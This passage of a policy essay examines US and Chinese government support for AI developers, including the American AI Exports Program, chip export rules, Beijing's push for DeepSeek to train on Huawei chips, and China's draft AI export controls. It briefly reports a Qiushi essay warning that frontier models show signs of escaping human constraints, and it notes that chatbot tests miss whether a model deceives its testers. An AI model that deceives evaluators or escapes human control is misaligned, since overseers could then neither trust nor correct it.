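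The plan builds on the American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by order in July 2025. Consortia of companies propose complete packages of chips, data, models, security and applications for foreign buyers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications. Within days of the *Journal*'s report, the department had chosen 33 consortia anchored by 19 companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). The anchors include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) adds the software company Salesforce. Most of these firms sell business software or security and do not compete to build the most capable model.

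They get modest help. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, a law firm's summary, lists introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licences and priority when the Commerce Department refers companies for federal financing. The help is conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026), and the criteria include a consortium's cybersecurity and the risk that its technology reaches the wrong users. These are real security demands, but they concern what happens to a product after the sale.

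So many developers share this status that it can hardly put any one of them ahead of its American rivals. Suppose that two of them are a month apart, and that extra foreign sales buy each enough compute to move two weeks faster. They would still be a month apart, so neither would gain any safety margin at home, though both would be two weeks further ahead of a Chinese developer that gained nothing. In Gan's model, a larger market would also increase the reward for speed and push every lab to race harder. Champion status does not depend on coming first, which limits that effect.

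The U.S. Department of Commerce says the American AI Exports Program exists to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. Widening one firm's lead was never its purpose. William Kimmitt, the department's under secretary for trade, argued in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that leadership depends on exports to allies. That is a reasonable view if the contest is over whose technology the world uses. Countries that build on American systems are also more likely to adopt whatever safety standards come with them. So far the programme's standards mostly concern security, but Commerce could easily add a safety standard, for example by favouring consortia whose model developer has published an auditor's findings.

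### Restricting chips and selling them

The American government helped its leading developers most directly by limiting their Chinese rivals. In November 2026 it acted against remote access to advanced chips, which Anthropic had complained about in its paper *2028*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports of these chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It requires data centres and chip exporters to check who really owns their customers. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned companies that report their activities.

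This backing places no conditions on the American developers that benefit. That matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader becomes less inclined to pause when its rival is held back. Still, the rule fits the safety argument better than any other American measure of the period.

The same government was also allowing chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow exports of Nvidia's H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the bureau approved licences for that many Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, based on records a House committee released in November. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many chips arrived.

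Supporters of the sales say that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will stay dependent on American technology, and that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will lose the customers it needs to improve. This is the same reasoning behind the exports programme, applied to a rival. Whatever its long-run merits, the chips that do arrive shorten the American lead in exchange for revenue and market share. The deal gives no developer time for safety, and Anthropic, which would have used that lead, opposed it.

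### What Beijing gave and what it wanted

DeepSeek developed without much direct state money. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for its early models through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The government took notice as DeepSeek became successful. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang spoke at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang, and four weeks later Xi Jinping met him and other business leaders in Beijing.

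The Chinese state mostly backs the industry as a whole. In January 2025 it set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion, and many cities give AI companies vouchers to spend on compute. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. The council wants AI used throughout the economy, much as the American government wants a large ecosystem, and it puts little weight on who has the best model in a given month.

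The support came with political conditions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might give away secrets or face arrest. Companies must also pass a security assessment and register a model before offering the public a chatbot. This gives the Chinese government a power over releases that the American government lacks, which it could use as the FDA used its power over vaccines. In practice the tests largely concern what a chatbot says, beginning with whether it respects "core socialist values". The government argues that a product used by hundreds of millions of people can spread falsehood and unrest, and some of the required checks, such as those for fraud or discrimination, would be sensible anywhere. But the tests are a poor way to find out whether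 a model deceives its testers.

### Huawei chips and DeepSeek's delay

Beijing's most disruptive request to a leading developer was probably that DeepSeek switch chips. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that, after DeepSeek released R1, the authorities had encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them but had persistent technical problems, and it never completed a successful run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, the easier job of running a finished model. The newspaper's sources said the training problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a launch planned for May.

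The report relies on unnamed sources, so it is not proof, but other evidence fits it. When DeepSeek released V3.1 that August, it said it had designed the model's number format for upcoming Chinese chips, so it was clearly adapting its work to them. Its next major version, V4, arrived only in April 2026. But the *Financial Times* also blamed slow data labelling, and DeepSeek released two improved versions of its older model in between. Official pressure therefore probably delayed DeepSeek in 2025 by an unknown number of months.

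The pressure extended beyond DeepSeek. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, and in November Reuters reported that Beijing had banned foreign AI chips from new data centres built with state money. That month the *Financial Times* also reported that local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips, which need more electricity for the same work. This subsidy is conditional, like the contracts Jensen and colleagues suggested studying, but it depends on who made the chips, not on safety.

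American policy gives Beijing a strong argument for asking developers to use Huawei's chips. Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, so any developer that relied on the chip was exposed to sudden changes in US policy. Learning to use Huawei's chips takes months now but may protect Chinese developers later. There is some sign that this is working. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's newest chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. That traffic is only inference, though, and a leading developer also needs chips that can train models.

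The effect on the race was the same as if Beijing had made its best-known developer pause for some months. The delay led to no safety work, because DeepSeek's engineers spent it getting unfamiliar hardware to run. The American lead grew without any subsidy from Washington.

### Export licences and warnings about loss of control

In October 2026 Beijing proposed its own export controls. The draft list covers 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. Technology already made public would be exempt, and open-source releases would get simpler licences. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports in advance until the list is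 final.

The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls have a fair safety case, since nobody can recall a dangerous model from a foreign server. The draft also gives officials a way to favour particular firms. That month Chinese state media said Beijing had cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, to take their models overseas, as Stan notes. Export controls do not slow the training of the next model, and they mainly give the state more say over where Chinese AI goes.

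Chinese officials have also recently written about the larger danger. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

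The essay weakens Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause", because a leadership that expects to lose control of its own AI has a selfish reason to slow down. Katzke and Futerman's hope for mutual reassurance depends on leaders expecting that loss of control. But an essay is easy to publish, and this one also supports Beijing's wish for a larger part in writing global rules. It would be better evidence if Beijing made a Chinese developer delay a model because of how it behaved in tests, which the registration system already gives regulators the power to do.
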